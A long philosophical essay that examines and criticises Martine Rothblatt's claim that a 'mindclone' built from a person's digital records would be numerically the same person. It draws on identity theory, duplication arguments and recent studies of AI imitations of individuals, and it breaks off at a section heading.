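# Martine Rothblatt on personal identity: whether a mindclone is the same person as its original

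## What a mindclone is, and what "the same person" can mean

Martine Rothblatt, an American lawyer and entrepreneur, argues that software built from the digital record of a person's life could be that same person. She calls such a software mind a mindclone. If she is right, someone with a mindclone would live both in a body and in software, and could go on living in the software after the body died.

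Rothblatt has spent most of her career outside philosophy. According to the biography on Macmillan's *Virtually Human* page, she founded Sirius Satellite Radio in 1990 and the biotechnology company United Therapeutics in 1996, the latter while looking for a cure for her daughter's rare disease, and she holds a doctorate in medical ethics. She set out her case for mindclones in short essays between 2009 and 2011, then in two academic papers of 2012 and in the book *Virtually Human* (2014). Sterling (2013), the editor of a biotechnology magazine, heard her tell more than a thousand people in New York that a mindclone "enables effective immortality for a person's consciousness". SXSW's *AI, Immortality and the Future of Selves* describes her 2015 talk at the festival, which included a discussion of BINA48, a robot she had commissioned as an early mindclone of her wife, Bina.

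### From mindfile to mindclone

A mindclone is built from what Rothblatt calls a mindfile, the stored digital record of a person's mannerisms, personality, recollections, feelings, beliefs, attitudes and values. Her examples for a 2010 talk announced by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) were diaries, videos, chats, recorded phone calls and answers to personality questionnaires. Social media posts count too, so many people have started a mindfile without meaning to. In *Martine Rothblatt explains the future of mindclones*, a 2014 interview, Hiscott quotes her as "pretty convinced" that more than half of a typical American's memories and daily experiences already had a digital copy, though that estimate looks like a guess.

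Mindware is the still-hypothetical software that would turn this record into a working mind. In her April 2009 essay *What is Mindware?*, Rothblatt described it as an operating system that thinks and feels as a human mind does and takes its settings from a mindfile. She kept the definition almost word for word in the 2014 book, in a passage that Hiscott quotes, and added a comparison with the sliders in editing software.

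Suppose a woman named Ana has kept thirty years of emails, videos and diaries. Mindware would search them for words, phrases and signs of feeling, and build a map of the associations in Ana's mind. Rothblatt's own example is an apple. For Ana, the word might bring up a taste, a picture in a school book and an orchard she disliked. Mindware would store each association with a positive or negative value and a weight for how likely it is to come up, so that the software would bring up apples when Ana would have. It would also score her personality, choose the framework that fits her best, and add her particular memories and habits to it. Rothblatt compares the process to a police sketch artist's work. The artist starts from a basic type of face, adds what the witnesses remember, rubs some of it out and tries again.

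Rothblatt (2011), in *How can a mindclone be an exact copy of a person's mind?*, also treats a person's pattern of forgetting as something mindware has to get right, with its own settings. If Ana talks in detail about last week's sports scores but only sketchily about last month's, mindware could plot how fast she forgets sport, then do the same for subjects that matter to her more or less.

Where the record has gaps, mindware would interpolate, make reasoned guesses and draw on general information about people from Ana's social and cultural background. So some of the opinions the mindclone took for Ana's would really be opinions typical of her time and place, and the mindclone would have no obvious way of telling which.

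Mindware would run thousands of mock conversations with draft versions of the mind and compare them with real conversations in the mindfile, stopping when further rounds brought no improvement. Rothblatt calls this end point "Turing-equivalence", after Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell it from a human being in conversation. The name doesn't quite match what she needs, because a program can pass for a human being without passing for Ana. The comparison with Ana's own conversations has to show that the program passes for her, and it can check only those sides of her that somebody recorded.

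Rothblatt calls the software mind that mindware would produce from a mindfile a mindclone, and the biological person behind the mindfile its original. *What Are Mindclones?* (2009) describes a software version of a mind that experiences reality from whatever machine it runs on, so she means a conscious being, not a good impersonation. *Mindclone Technoselves* (2012) defines the word more narrowly, as a software mind that experts judge to be close enough to its original "as to share a single identity". That definition settles whether a mindclone is the same person as its original, because a software mind that wasn't the same person would not count as a mindclone. The question stays open only if the word means the conscious software mind that mindware would produce from one person's mindfile, whether or not that mind is the same person.

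Rothblatt thinks software could be conscious, because she takes thoughts and emotions to be patterns among symbols that can be the same in a computer as in a brain. She grants that nobody can yet settle the matter. She lists the philosopher David Chalmers among those who hold a rival view, and says he believes in a metaphysical spirit. This is odd, since Olson's *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* cites Chalmers for a long defence of the idea that a computer could be, or at least house, a person.

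Olson, a philosopher who doubts that anyone could move into a computer, distinguishes the claim that there could be a person in a computer from the claim that you or I could become one. The two are often made together, but the second does not follow from the first. There might be gods, he says, even if none of us could become a god. Rothblatt's argument about identity concerns the second claim and needs the first as a premise.

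### A record in place of a brain scan

Most writers who imagine moving a mind into a computer start with a brain scan, which would capture the connections between nerve cells for a computer to simulate. A mindfile instead holds only what Ana said, wrote and did, and mindware would have to infer from this a mind that could have produced it. A good enough scan might pick up a memory that Ana never mentioned to anyone, but her mindfile would miss it unless the memory showed in something else she did.

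Rothblatt thinks this loses less than it seems to. In the abstract of her 2010 talk, she wrote that people "way overestimate" the importance of copying the brain's structure, and that reconstruction from mindfiles would be good enough for nearly everyone. Her best-known reason is a comparison with flight, from *Why Worry About This Sci-Fi Stuff Now?* (2009). Copying the bird itself, including its flapping wings, would be what she calls structural replication. Engineers instead used propellers, jet engines and mostly fixed wings to copy what the bird does, which she calls functional replication. Mindware would likewise copy what the brain does, using large cross-referenced databases and language programs in place of neurons. She thinks copying the brain's structure would be slower, but doesn't claim it would fail.

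The comparison shows that one function can have more than one mechanism, but it can't show that consciousness is such a function. Another limit matters more for Rothblatt's purpose. Engineers wanted flight of any kind and didn't need to copy a particular swallow. Ana needs her own mind, so a method that reliably produced a mind, but not hers, would be no use to her.

So something has to pin the software down to Ana, and here Rothblatt offers some arithmetic. Many psychologists describe personality with five broad traits: openness, conscientiousness, extroversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Let mindware score each trait from −100 to +100, which gives 201 possible scores. The number of possible personality frameworks is then

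201 × 201 × 201 × 201 × 201 = 328,080,401,001,

or about 328 billion, far more than the number of people alive. Rothblatt infers that each person could have a unique framework, and that the fit would therefore probably be very good, much as jeans fit more people when they come in more sizes.

The multiplication is right, but it is weak support for the conclusion. A set of scores can be unique without describing a person, as a passport number is. Having many sizes helps only if they measure what makes jeans fit, and it is doubtful that any reading of a mindfile could tell a score of +50 from one of +51. Rothblatt does say that the exact figures are only for illustration. Perhaps she is better read as arguing that broad personality is the easy part, requiring a modest search through known types, and that most of what is distinctive about Ana would come from the many facts added to it.

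In an essay on the cost of mindcloning, published by IEET, Rothblatt estimates that a mindfile takes about a gigabyte of storage a month. She bases this on the experience of Gordon Bell, a computer engineer who recorded his own life digitally. Over eighty years this comes to 960 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. People remember a small part of what happens to them. Rothblatt cites the nineteenth-century psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who found that people typically lose more than half of new information within an hour and keep about a fifth of it after a few days. A mindclone of Ana would need the memories that strong feeling or repetition had fixed in her, but not a complete record of her life, which Ana doesn't have either.

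This means storage is not an obstacle, but a file's size in gigabytes is a poor measure of how much of a person it contains. An hour of video from a dull party may contain less of Ana than one page of her diary.

The harder problem is the software. In 2009 Rothblatt expected the first, expensive mindclones within ten to twenty years and a mass market within twenty to thirty. She based this on hardware growth. A computer with 2/100,000 of the capacity of a human mind would pass the human level in sixteen years if its capacity doubled every year, or in thirty-two if it doubled every two years. She assumed the software would arrive no later than the hardware, but said she could not prove this because there is no count of lines of code to plot against a mind. In 2014 Hiscott reported that she expected the first conscious mindclone in about twenty years, or around 2034. The argument about identity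 doesn't depend on the date, because it concerns what would be true if a mindclone worked.

### One thing, or two things alike

Suppose the mindclone talks, remembers and feels as Ana does. Is it the same person as Ana? "Same" can mean two things here. *Personal Identity*, a chapter in an introductory philosophy textbook, uses coins to explain the difference. Two new dimes look and weigh the same, which philosophers call qualitative identity or qualitative similarity, but they are still two dimes. Numerical identity means being one and the same thing. If you bump into Fred in the street, and Fred is the boy who sat next to you in third grade, there is only one Fred, however much he has changed.

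Either relation can hold without the other. The dimes are alike but are two separate coins, while Ana is the same person at six and at sixty even though she has changed in almost every way. People often say that they are no longer the person they were. The philosophy text *What Makes You You* attributes this to confusing the two relations, since there has to be one person who was like that then and is like this now. Rothblatt wrote in the 2012 chapter that "None of us are the people we were as children", which is true of our qualities. As a claim about numerical identity, it would be false and would contradict her 2009 remark that people who grow and change are still the same person.

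In everyday use, "identity" can also mean a person's qualities, as when somebody retires and feels that she has lost her identity. Rothblatt often uses the word in a sense close to this. In *What Are Mindclones?* she asks the reader to think of identity as a unique pattern of thinking that can occur in two or more substrates (the brain or computer in which a mind runs). A pattern can occur more than once, as the text of a novel does in thousands of printed copies, each an instantiation, or physical realisation, of that text. Rothblatt and her critics disagree in large part about whether Ana can have copies in the way a text can, or is more like one of the printed books.

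### What keeps Ana the same person

Philosophers have several accounts of what makes a later person numerically the same as an earlier one. The most popular, according to Olson, appeals to psychological continuity. On this view, Ana at sixty is the same person as Ana at six because an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character connects them, in which each stage resembles the one before and is caused by it. Even if she has forgotten her sixth birthday, it is enough that she remembers being thirty and that at thirty she remembered more of being a child. Many transhumanists, who hope to use technology to escape the limits of human biology, hold some version of this view, according to an article in Nautilus that names the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Rothblatt holds a version of it too. In 2011 she argued that a mindclone and its original are one because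 they share memories, emotions and patterns of thinking, and she called this a continuity of self.

On another account, Ana is a human animal, and she lasts as long as that animal lives, whatever happens to her memories. Strawson, in *Is R2-D2 a person?*, calls philosophers who think this "animalists" and counts Olson among the leading ones.

An older answer is the soul. If Ana is, or has, an immaterial soul, then she is wherever that soul is, and no amount of data could show whether it had gone into a machine. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Rothblatt mentioned the view that God breathed spirit into the flesh brain, and reported the reply that God might as well breathe the same spirit into a mechanical one. But "the same spirit" is ambiguous in the same way as the dimes example. A spirit of the same kind would make the machine conscious, but it would take Ana's own soul to make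 the machine Ana.

In this example, Ana switches on her mindclone on Monday. It greets her, remembers as much of her childhood as her mindfile allows, and believes that it is Ana. Ana is healthy and goes on with her week, while the mindclone spends its own week reading and talking to her friends. On Friday her body dies, and the mindclone keeps running.

An animalist can say without difficulty that Ana died on Friday and that the mindclone was always somebody else. Someone who believes in souls may have to admit not knowing whether the mindclone is Ana. For a defender of psychological continuity, the mindclone has a serious claim to be Ana, at least if continuity through a mindfile is good enough, but on Wednesday the woman eating breakfast in Ana's kitchen has a serious claim too. Rothblatt holds that on Wednesday there is one person, with what she calls a dual-substrate identity, and that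 on Saturday Ana is still alive and has a form of what she calls techno-immortality.

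## Why Rothblatt says the same mind is the same person

Rothblatt makes her case in pieces, over several essays, but it comes down to four steps:

1. A person is a mind, not a body.
2. A mind is a pattern of traits and memories.
3. Software can carry that pattern.
4. So the person is wherever the pattern is, and a working mindclone of Ana is Ana.

The third step is a forecast about technology. The first two are philosophical claims that would need defending even if mindware were already available.

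Rothblatt's fullest statement is an essay that IEET published in October 2009. She compares identity to a "fuzzy cloud" that covers every place where someone's mannerisms, memories, beliefs and values exist. Taken literally, this means Ana exists on a disk in a drawer, because her mindfile records all those things before any mindware runs. Rothblatt can avoid this conclusion by requiring the pattern to be active, and she does describe a mindclone as a mindfile that mindware is using.

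Rothblatt expects people to resist the idea, since nobody has ever met a mind outside its own brain. Before Einstein, she says, people assumed that the speed of light depended on the motion of its source, as the speed of a rock thrown from a train does. This is a fair warning that intuition can mislead. But physicists could test Einstein's theory by measurement, and explaining why people tie identity to one body doesn't show that they are mistaken.

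### The a = b = c proof

The October 2009 essay also contains a short proof, in which Rothblatt uses what she calls the associative law: if a = b and b = c, then a = c. This rule is actually transitivity. Associativity concerns grouping, as in (2 + 3) + 4 = 2 + (3 + 4). The mislabeling doesn't affect the proof, because identity is transitive.

In the proof, a is Ana's identity, b is the key memories and characteristic thought patterns in her brain, and c is the mindclone. But one set of memories is in a brain and the other is in a computer, so Rothblatt gives them separate labels, ba and bc. With those labels written in, the proof runs:

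- a derives from ba;
- ba is no different from bc;
- so c is the same as a.

The equals sign stands for dependence in the first line, likeness in the second, and identity only in the conclusion. Likewise, a dime's value derives from its markings, and the two dimes' markings are alike, so the dimes have the same value, but it doesn't follow that there is only one dime.

Rothblatt often uses words that suggest a mindclone is like its original rather than the same person. The abstract of Rothblatt's 2012 chapter describes software that reproduces "a close facsimile" of a person's apparent consciousness, and a facsimile is a separate thing from its original. In a passage from the 2014 book quoted by The Daily Dot, the mindclone knows itself to be "a software analog" of someone's mind.

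Rothblatt could close the gap by strengthening her second step to claim that Ana is the pattern itself, as a novel is its text, rather than something that has the pattern. The proof would then be valid but unnecessary, because accepting this premise already means accepting that Ana is wherever her pattern is. Anyone who thinks Ana is more like one printed copy of the novel will reject the premise.

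### Who is arguing in a circle?

In *What Are Mindclones?*, Rothblatt wrote that one or two people at her conference talks usually insist that a mindclone cannot be the same person as its original because it is not the same person. She calls this circular argument a tautology. She says these questioners think that a person is their body, while she insists that a person is their mind.

If the questioners said no more than that, they gave no reason for their view. Rothblatt also merely insists on hers. The essay explains why people might be biased in favour of bodies, but it gives no independent reason to think that a person is a mind. Someone who holds that a person is a living organism could fairly say that she has assumed the point in dispute.

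A familiar thought experiment would support Rothblatt's view a little. If surgeons moved Ana's brain into another body, most people would expect Ana to wake up there, so perhaps her mind matters more than her arms and legs do. But her brain has moved too, so the example doesn't support the idea that she could go somewhere without it.

The people at the microphone may also have had a better objection than the one Rothblatt heard. They could agree that Ana is a mind and still think that the mindclone is a second mind exactly like hers. Rothblatt writes that anyone who accepts that a mind can be duplicated has "accepted that a single identity can occur at least twice". But duplicating something, such as a key, can produce two separate things that are exactly alike.

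### Copies that leave things out

A mindfile has gaps, but Rothblatt says people forget things too and still count as the same people. She says that even when a patient has amnesia or dementia, we do not doubt who they are until the final stages of Alzheimer's disease.

Her favourite illustration is the rescue of Yiddish literature. As a young student, Aaron Lansky set out with a few friends to collect Yiddish books before their owners' families threw them away. They gathered more than a million volumes, but the cheap paper was crumbling, so Lansky raised money to digitise the collection. Rothblatt says the literature would be alive even if only 98% of it existed in digital form.

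The literature would be the same, because a literature isn't any particular set of books. But if a reader's grandmother's copy of a book was thrown away, she could order a reprint, and nobody would say that her grandmother's copy had survived. So the example helps Rothblatt only if a person is like a literature, which is again the strong form of her second step.

The dementia case is worse for her view. If identity follows memories and personality, it should fade as they do, yet by her own account we still treat the patient as the same person after much of both has gone. The obvious explanation is that the patient is still the same living human being.

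In the January 2011 essay, Rothblatt asked how different a mindclone and its original can be "without losing a common identity". She answered that they must share core memories and forget other things in a "comfortably similar" way. She compared them to identical twins, who are still twins despite countless small differences between their bodies. But twins are two people, so the comparison fits her argument poorly.

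A percentage also doesn't show what is missing. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026), a framework for thinking about AI personality clones, reviews five experiments in which people judged moral traits more essential to identity than memories. It also describes a study of 248 people caring for patients with degenerative brain disease, in which the loss of moral character did more than memory loss to make carers feel that the patient's identity had changed. These judgments concern identity in the everyday sense, but they suggest that a mindclone with 98% of Ana's memories and none of her conscience would seem like a stranger to her family.

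"Similar enough" has a logical problem as well. Suppose that Ana's mindclone keeps 98% of her, that somebody later copies the mindclone onto a new system and keeps 98% of that, and so on, and that nothing lost ever comes back. The share of Ana left in the nth copy is 0.98ⁿ, and

0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49.

Each copy is similar enough to the one before, but the thirty-fifth has less than half of Ana. If being similar enough made two things identical, the thirty-fifth copy would be Ana, because each copy would be identical to the one before it. But it would also not be Ana, because it isn't similar enough to her. It can't be both, so being similar enough isn't the same as being identical.

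A defender of psychological continuity has a good reply, which is to trace identity through the chain of copies instead of comparing a later copy directly with the original. On this view the thirty-fifth copy is Ana, and so is the four-hundredth, which keeps about 0.03% of her. That may be less absurd than it sounds, since a woman of ninety might share very little with the child she was at three. But the later copy is then Ana because of how each stage came out of the last, and how closely a mindclone resembles its original matters much less than Rothblatt says.

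She also sometimes tries to avoid the problem by saying that identity comes in degrees, existing "to a greater or lesser extent". But philosophers usually understand numerical identity as all or nothing, so Fred either is the boy from third grade or he isn't. If Rothblatt means a graded relation, she must give up the proof, because equality isn't graded. She might do better to argue that identity is not what matters, as the philosopher Derek Parfit did in a 1971 article. *Identity and Continuity of Experience* summarises that article as denying identity the importance it normally has in questions about survival. That would be a different claim from her claim that the mindclone is the same person.

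### Ageing and copying

Rothblatt relies more on the comparison with growing older than on the proof, and she kept the comparison in her 2014 book. According to the Kirkus review, she argues that you remain the same person even though your thoughts and behaviour change over time, and that a mindclone is merely separated from you in space instead of time.

Ageing shows that a person can change a great deal and still be the same person. Rothblatt needs to show that enough likeness makes something the same person, and ageing can't show that. Likeness isn't what makes Ana at sixty the same person as Ana at thirty, since a stranger might be more like the thirty-year-old than the sixty-year-old is.

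Ageing also involves a particular kind of causal connection. Ana's brain on Tuesday developed from her brain on Monday, and a memory of Monday persists in the tissue that formed it. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes two routes from a brain to a computer: replacing parts of the brain over time, or scanning it and loading the result into a machine. Gradual replacement looks quite like ageing, because one process continues throughout. A scan looks less like ageing, and a mindfile is even less like it, because a mindfile doesn't start from the brain at all.

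Rothblatt's defenders can answer that the route by which a memory reaches the mindclone shouldn't matter as long as it is reliable. A cochlear implant carries sound to the nerve by an artificial route, and the person with the implant still hears. If the mindclone has a memory of Ana's childhood because Ana had that childhood and described it in her diary, then the memory has the right sort of cause, even if the route is unusual.

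This reply is strong for the parts of Ana that somebody recorded, but it doesn't cover the gaps that mindware would fill with guesses. Suppose the mindclone has Ana's view of divorce only because most women of her age and town share it. Her own opinion played no part in producing the mindclone's, so the match is luck, and even a generous account of continuity wouldn't count it. A reliable cause can also produce a duplicate while the original still exists, as a photocopier does, and Rothblatt has to say what happens then.

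### The Terasem experiment

Rothblatt has always wanted the question to be testable. *An Experiment to Test the Ability of Digitally-Stored Mindfiles* (Rothblatt 2008), adapted from a July 2007 lecture, proposes that two psychologists separately interview a living person for twenty-five hours over a year. Later, two psychologists do the same with the software that is supposed to revive that person. The two teams then compare notes. If they agree, with a probability above 80%, that the consciousness is the same, the software counts as the "conscious continuation" of the original.

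Rothblatt took the twenty-five hours from the counselling that surgeons then required before transgender surgery, and said there was nothing magic about the number. The 80% comes from a questionnaire on self-consciousness. When people took it twice, two weeks apart, their scores correlated at 0.79 on one part and 0.84 on another. She read this as a probability of about 0.8 that the same person would get the same score, but a correlation measures how closely people keep their positions relative to one another. The consistency of questionnaire scores also doesn't show how sure four psychologists should be that they have met the same person.

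Terasem Movement, the organisation behind the experiment, collected mindfiles through two websites. One of them, CyBeRev, offered more than 100,000 questions by the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge. A person answering one a minute for eight hours a day would take about seven months to finish. By August 2011 each site had about 500 participants.

By 2012 Rothblatt had given the experiment a null hypothesis, a default claim that the evidence could overturn. In this version psychologists interview the software for a year and compare it with the mindfile. This is more practical, since many of the originals will be dead by then, but it is a weaker test. The 2008 interviews would have provided evidence about Ana that didn't come from her mindfile. If the psychologists have only the record from which mindware built the mindclone, they can't notice anything that record left out. The book proposed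 a similar check for general use. The Escapist's review describes government approval of mindware, modeled on drug approval, and a year-long process in which a cyberpsychologist confirms that clone and original are the same mind.

Rothblatt conceded in 2008 that there was no objective way to be certain of someone's awareness, and that psychologists were a proxy. In 2011 she added that neither the original nor the mindclone could know the other's inner thoughts, and that each could only make a "best guess" from conversation, as people do about whether a husband or mother loves them. She thinks such guesses are good enough, and for consciousness perhaps they are. But she defends the use of psychologists by pointing out that courts rely on them to judge whether a defendant knew right from wrong, and courts don't ask them to settle questions of identity, such as whether the defendant is the person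 who was arrested.

### How well software imitates particular people

Nobody has built mindware, but language models, which learn to generate text by training on vast amounts of it, can now imitate particular people to some extent. This is relevant to the third step of the argument.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person would. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, the model's answer matched the person's 69% of the time. People who took the survey again two weeks later repeated their answers 81% of the time, so the model did 85% as well as they did. Given only basic facts such as age, race and politics instead of the transcript, it did 71% as well.

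In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test. They gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as sharing misinformation and attitudes toward hiring algorithms. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the imitations scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for imitations based only on demographic facts and 0.629 for random answers. The average correlation between people and their imitations was about 0.20, so the imitations captured only a little of how one person differed from the next. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly warns that a low average error on personality questionnaires is not by itself evidence that a model has captured an individual.

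Newer models do better. In a revision of November 2026, Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 both the interview and a set of survey answers, and it matched people's answers 72.8% of the time. A smaller model that they trained on the participants' responses reached 75.2%, about 95% of the 79.5% rate at which people matched their own answers when asked again. The gain didn't extend to economic games, in which people share or risk money. In those games, no model working from a prompt predicted a person's choices better than the group's average did.

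Convincing people who know the original is harder than doing well on a survey. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) imitated one volunteer using ten years of the volunteer's private messages, a record close to a mindfile. Five strangers who had read a short profile of the volunteer ranked some of the imitations above the real answers. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real answers first most often. The study used a small model, so it probably understates what the best models can now do.

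*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI imitation of its lead author in live conversation. The system drew on 434,085 messages from his conversations over about a decade, along with a personality test and a short autobiography. In ten-minute text chats, his friends picked the AI in 7 of 10 rounds against another friend pretending to be him, and picked him in 13 of 20 rounds against the AI. There were too few rounds to distinguish either result from chance. The AI tended to exaggerate his style, using too many emojis, and seldom pushed back when someone insulted him. It ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was long out of date when the paper appeared.

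Brunet separates three senses of identity in such studies: resemblance to a particular person, resemblance to human beings in general, and being an individual with something of one's own to lose. Survey scores measure a narrow part of the first. Brunet found no study in which judges dealt with a clone over weeks or months, which is roughly what Rothblatt's year of interviews would involve. Brunet argues that comparing the clone with what the original actually did would be a mistake over so long a period, because the original wouldn't have done exactly the same thing twice. The clone's behavior should instead fall within the range of things that person might have done.

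Brunet also suggests a measure of how hard a clone is to tell from its original. If p is the share of the time that judges choose correctly, the score is 1 − |2p − 1|, which is 1 when they do no better than chance and 0 when they are always right. The AI in the study by Wellyanto and colleagues scores 0.70 against the real man. But when the researchers first ran the game with only people, in groups of three friends, the judges picked the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, so a human friend doing an impression scores about 0.87.

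Nobody thinks the friend became the other person for ten minutes. Better judges in a longer test would catch the friend, but a good enough mindclone might pass. Even then, we would expect the same answers to every question whether the mindclone was Ana or only someone exactly like her, so no score could favour one over the other. A bad score would be more informative because, by Rothblatt's own standard, software that kept failing to resemble Ana would not be Ana.

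## One person in two places

Suppose Ana's mindclone passes every test and Rothblatt is right that it is Ana. Ana can then be eating breakfast in her kitchen while she is also reading as software on a computer across town. Rothblatt accepts this and calls it a dual-substrate identity, meaning that one person exists in a brain and in software at once.

According to *What Are Mindclones?*, Ana and the mindclone would normally share one mindfile, which high-speed wireless links would keep up to date so that each took note of what the other had done. Rothblatt admits that some people might fear losing control of their lives to a mindclone. She replies that giving a spouse access to a joint bank account doesn't stop most people from marrying, and that we will know our mindclones far better than we know our fiancés.

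She also compares a mindclone to a telephone call, which lets a voice be in two places at once. When Ana phones her sister, Ana's voice is in both houses, but Ana is in only one of them. Rothblatt seems to see this limit of the comparison. In *What If the Mindware Is Buggy* (2010), she wrote that mindclones "will actually be us, not just a telephonic echo of us".

*The Legal Status of Multiple Revived Versions of a Person* (Rothblatt, 2012) offers a better comparison. Critics had told Rothblatt that two versions of a person would soon have different experiences and so become different people. She answers that one person already has conflicting experiences and feelings, and that we call such a person "of two minds" without counting them as two people. But when Ana is torn over a job offer, the same woman feels the pull of both answers, which is why it is uncomfortable. If the woman in the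 kitchen wants the job and the mindclone doesn't, neither needs to feel torn.

Rothblatt says a person and their mindclone would still be one person after years apart, even if they didn't stay in touch. Some people and their mindclones would choose to live separately, as a blackjack player may split a pair of eights and play two hands. She gives the example of someone who lives in Ethiopia for ten years, visits a close friend, lives in China for ten years and visits again. Each time, the friend finds them changed but recognises them as the person who first left.

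The friend is right, but only one traveller has been away, and she remembers Ethiopia when she comes back from China. To match the mindclone case, one traveller would go to Ethiopia and another to China, and both would come to dinner on the same evening. The friend might recognise each of them but would still have two guests. Rothblatt slips when she says that after a parting neither side could forget that "someone else with their same mind exists", because "someone else" implies a second person.

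### The headache

At noon on Wednesday the woman in the kitchen has a headache and the mindclone has none. Call the woman brain-Ana and the mindclone software-Ana. On Monday morning, before anyone switched on the mindclone, there was only Ana. If both of Wednesday's candidates are the same person as she was, then:

1. Monday's Ana = brain-Ana.
2. Monday's Ana = software-Ana.
3. So brain-Ana = software-Ana.
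4. But brain-Ana has a headache at noon, and software-Ana does not.

One thing can't both have and lack the same property at the same time, so at least one line on the list is false. Line 4 is just a fact about Wednesday. Line 3 follows from the first two by the transitivity of identity. Rothblatt can't easily reject transitivity, because she used it in her own a = b = c proof.

The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the duplication argument in a 1957 paper, which Futility Closet's *Guy Incognito* (2011) quotes. A man named Charles seems to remember the life of Guy Fawkes, who tried to blow up the English Parliament in 1605. Everything historians can check is correct, and the rest is plausible and explains facts that had puzzled them. Williams argues that this doesn't make Charles Guy Fawkes, because the same thing could happen at the same time to his brother Robert. They can't both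 be Fawkes, because Fawkes would then be in two places at once and the brothers would be the same person. Rothblatt proposes something close to what Williams thought absurd, one person existing in two places at once.

Williams wanted to show that identity must depend on something that nobody can duplicate, and a human body looks like a good candidate. *Physical and psychological fission* (1999), a set of course notes from Pomona College, replies that if someone could split a body into two working halves, bodies would have the same problem, and the argument would be a puzzle about how anything lasts through time. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, imagines siblings who saw the family dining table in half and each hire a carpenter to build the missing side. So an animalist isn't entirely safe from duplication. But Ana's body has gone on as usual without being split, so an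 animalist can deny line 2.

Schneider (2008), in *Future Minds*, uses duplication to argue against "patternism", the view that a person is a pattern of memories and mental organisation. Ray Kurzweil, who later wrote the introduction to Rothblatt's book, gave the view its name. Schneider adapts a case of Derek Parfit's in which you are an astronaut, and a machine scans your brain, destroys it, sends the pattern to a distant planet and builds a new brain there from new matter. If the machine had left your brain alone, you would have been on Earth, and the person on the planet would have been someone else. Schneider argues that who that person is can't depend on whether another body lives or dies. The person on the planet therefore isn't you even when the machine destroys your brain, so having your pattern isn't enough to make someone you.

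The argument is weakest against Rothblatt where it claims that someone on Earth can't also be on the planet. Schneider treats this claim as obvious, but Rothblatt denies it, so it needs the support of the headache argument. The other step, that identity can't depend on what happens to a different body, is much harder to deny, and Rothblatt doesn't need to. It implies that if software-Ana is Ana on Saturday, after the body has died, she was already Ana on Wednesday. This is a problem for anyone who thinks the mindclone becomes Ana only when the original dies.

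Rothblatt could also answer the headache objection directly, by saying that Ana has a headache in her brain and none in her software, just as she might have a pain in her left foot and none in her right. A single road can likewise be wide in one village and narrow in the next. This does remove the contradiction, since having a headache in one place is compatible with lacking one in another.

However, it leaves a strange sort of person. When Ana's left foot hurts, one mind is aware of both feet, but on Wednesday nobody is aware of both the headache and its absence. If software-Ana reads a letter at noon, Ana both knows and doesn't know what it says, and whether she can tell you depends on which Ana you ask. It is hard to see what calling them one person achieves, apart from keeping the word.

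### Types, branches and a single subject

Walker, a philosopher who thinks people could survive being uploaded, rejects the duplication argument because he thinks it confuses two kinds of sameness. He uses Charles Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. If the word "the" appears twenty times on a page, there are twenty tokens of one type. *Hamlet* is also a type, and your copy and mine are tokens of it. If Ana is a type, brain-Ana and software-Ana can differ and still be tokens of the same Ana, just as two copies of *Hamlet* are the same play even if only one has a coffee stain.

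Walker concedes that uploading preserves the type but loses the token, because he thinks a token person lasts only as long as a particular body does. When a machine copies someone without destroying the original, he says the original has more claim to be that person than the replica, since the original is the same in both type and token. By that reasoning brain-Ana has the better claim on Wednesday, whereas Rothblatt treats the original and the mindclone as equals.

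It is also unclear what a type can do. A copy of *Hamlet* can get wet or go missing without anything happening to the play. If Ana is a type, brain-Ana has the headache and eats the toast, and Ana herself does so only in the sense that her tokens do. Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that someone could upload a mind only if minds were abstract objects of this kind, and that the leading theories of personal identity assume they are not. Psychological continuity is one of those theories, so Rothblatt may not be able to combine it with the type view as easily as she does.

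Michael Cerullo, who writes about uploading, treats persons as concrete things that can branch. On his view, Ana's stream of consciousness would continue in both her brain and the software, provided the software had at least half of her psychological structure. Patients can lose one brain hemisphere and still seem to carry on as themselves. In other patients, surgeons cut the main connection between the hemispheres to treat severe epilepsy, and Cerullo reads later tests as evidence of two conscious selves. He argues that if the patient would have continued in either half alone, the patient continues in both. In 2023, Carboncopies published another defence of branching identity, against the view that the original stream stays in the brain while a new one starts in the upload.

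How to interpret those patients is disputed, but even if Cerullo is right about them, his view does not support Rothblatt's claim that the original and the mindclone are one person. He avoids the contradiction by setting numerical identity aside and asking only whether consciousness continues. One stream of consciousness can continue in two, as a river can divide into two separate channels. By his account, the brain and the upload both come from Monday's Ana but become different selves as soon as their experiences differ, so by Wednesday there are two selves.

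Daniel Kolak argues in *I am you* (2004) that the bodily and psychological borders between us don't separate one person from another, and that we are all the same person. On this view, brain-Ana and software-Ana are the same person, but so are Ana and everyone else.

That view is too broad for Rothblatt's purposes. If Ana is everyone, she doesn't need a mindclone to survive Friday, because she would survive as everyone else. Rothblatt also believes that some software minds, which she calls bemans, are separate people, and that killing one would be a form of murder and not something like suicide. In the 2012 chapter on mindclones and legal identity, Rothblatt cites Kolak's book, but only for the much milder point that personality and memories are always changing.

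Of these views, Walker's fits Rothblatt's words best. The pattern of thinking she describes in her 2009 essay is a type, and the "multiple instantiations of the same identity" in her 2012 article would be its tokens.

Other passages suggest that the mindclone and its original are two parts of a single person. In March 2010 she called them "one being living across two forms or substrates". The 2009 essay refers to "both parts of the single identity" and compares losing the body to losing a limb, only worse. On this reading, brain-Ana and software-Ana are each only part of Ana, and a headache in one part is no more a contradiction than a sore foot. This may be the most defensible version of her view. But calling two things parts of one person doesn't make them so, and the obvious candidate for what unites these two is the link between them.

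### Keeping in step

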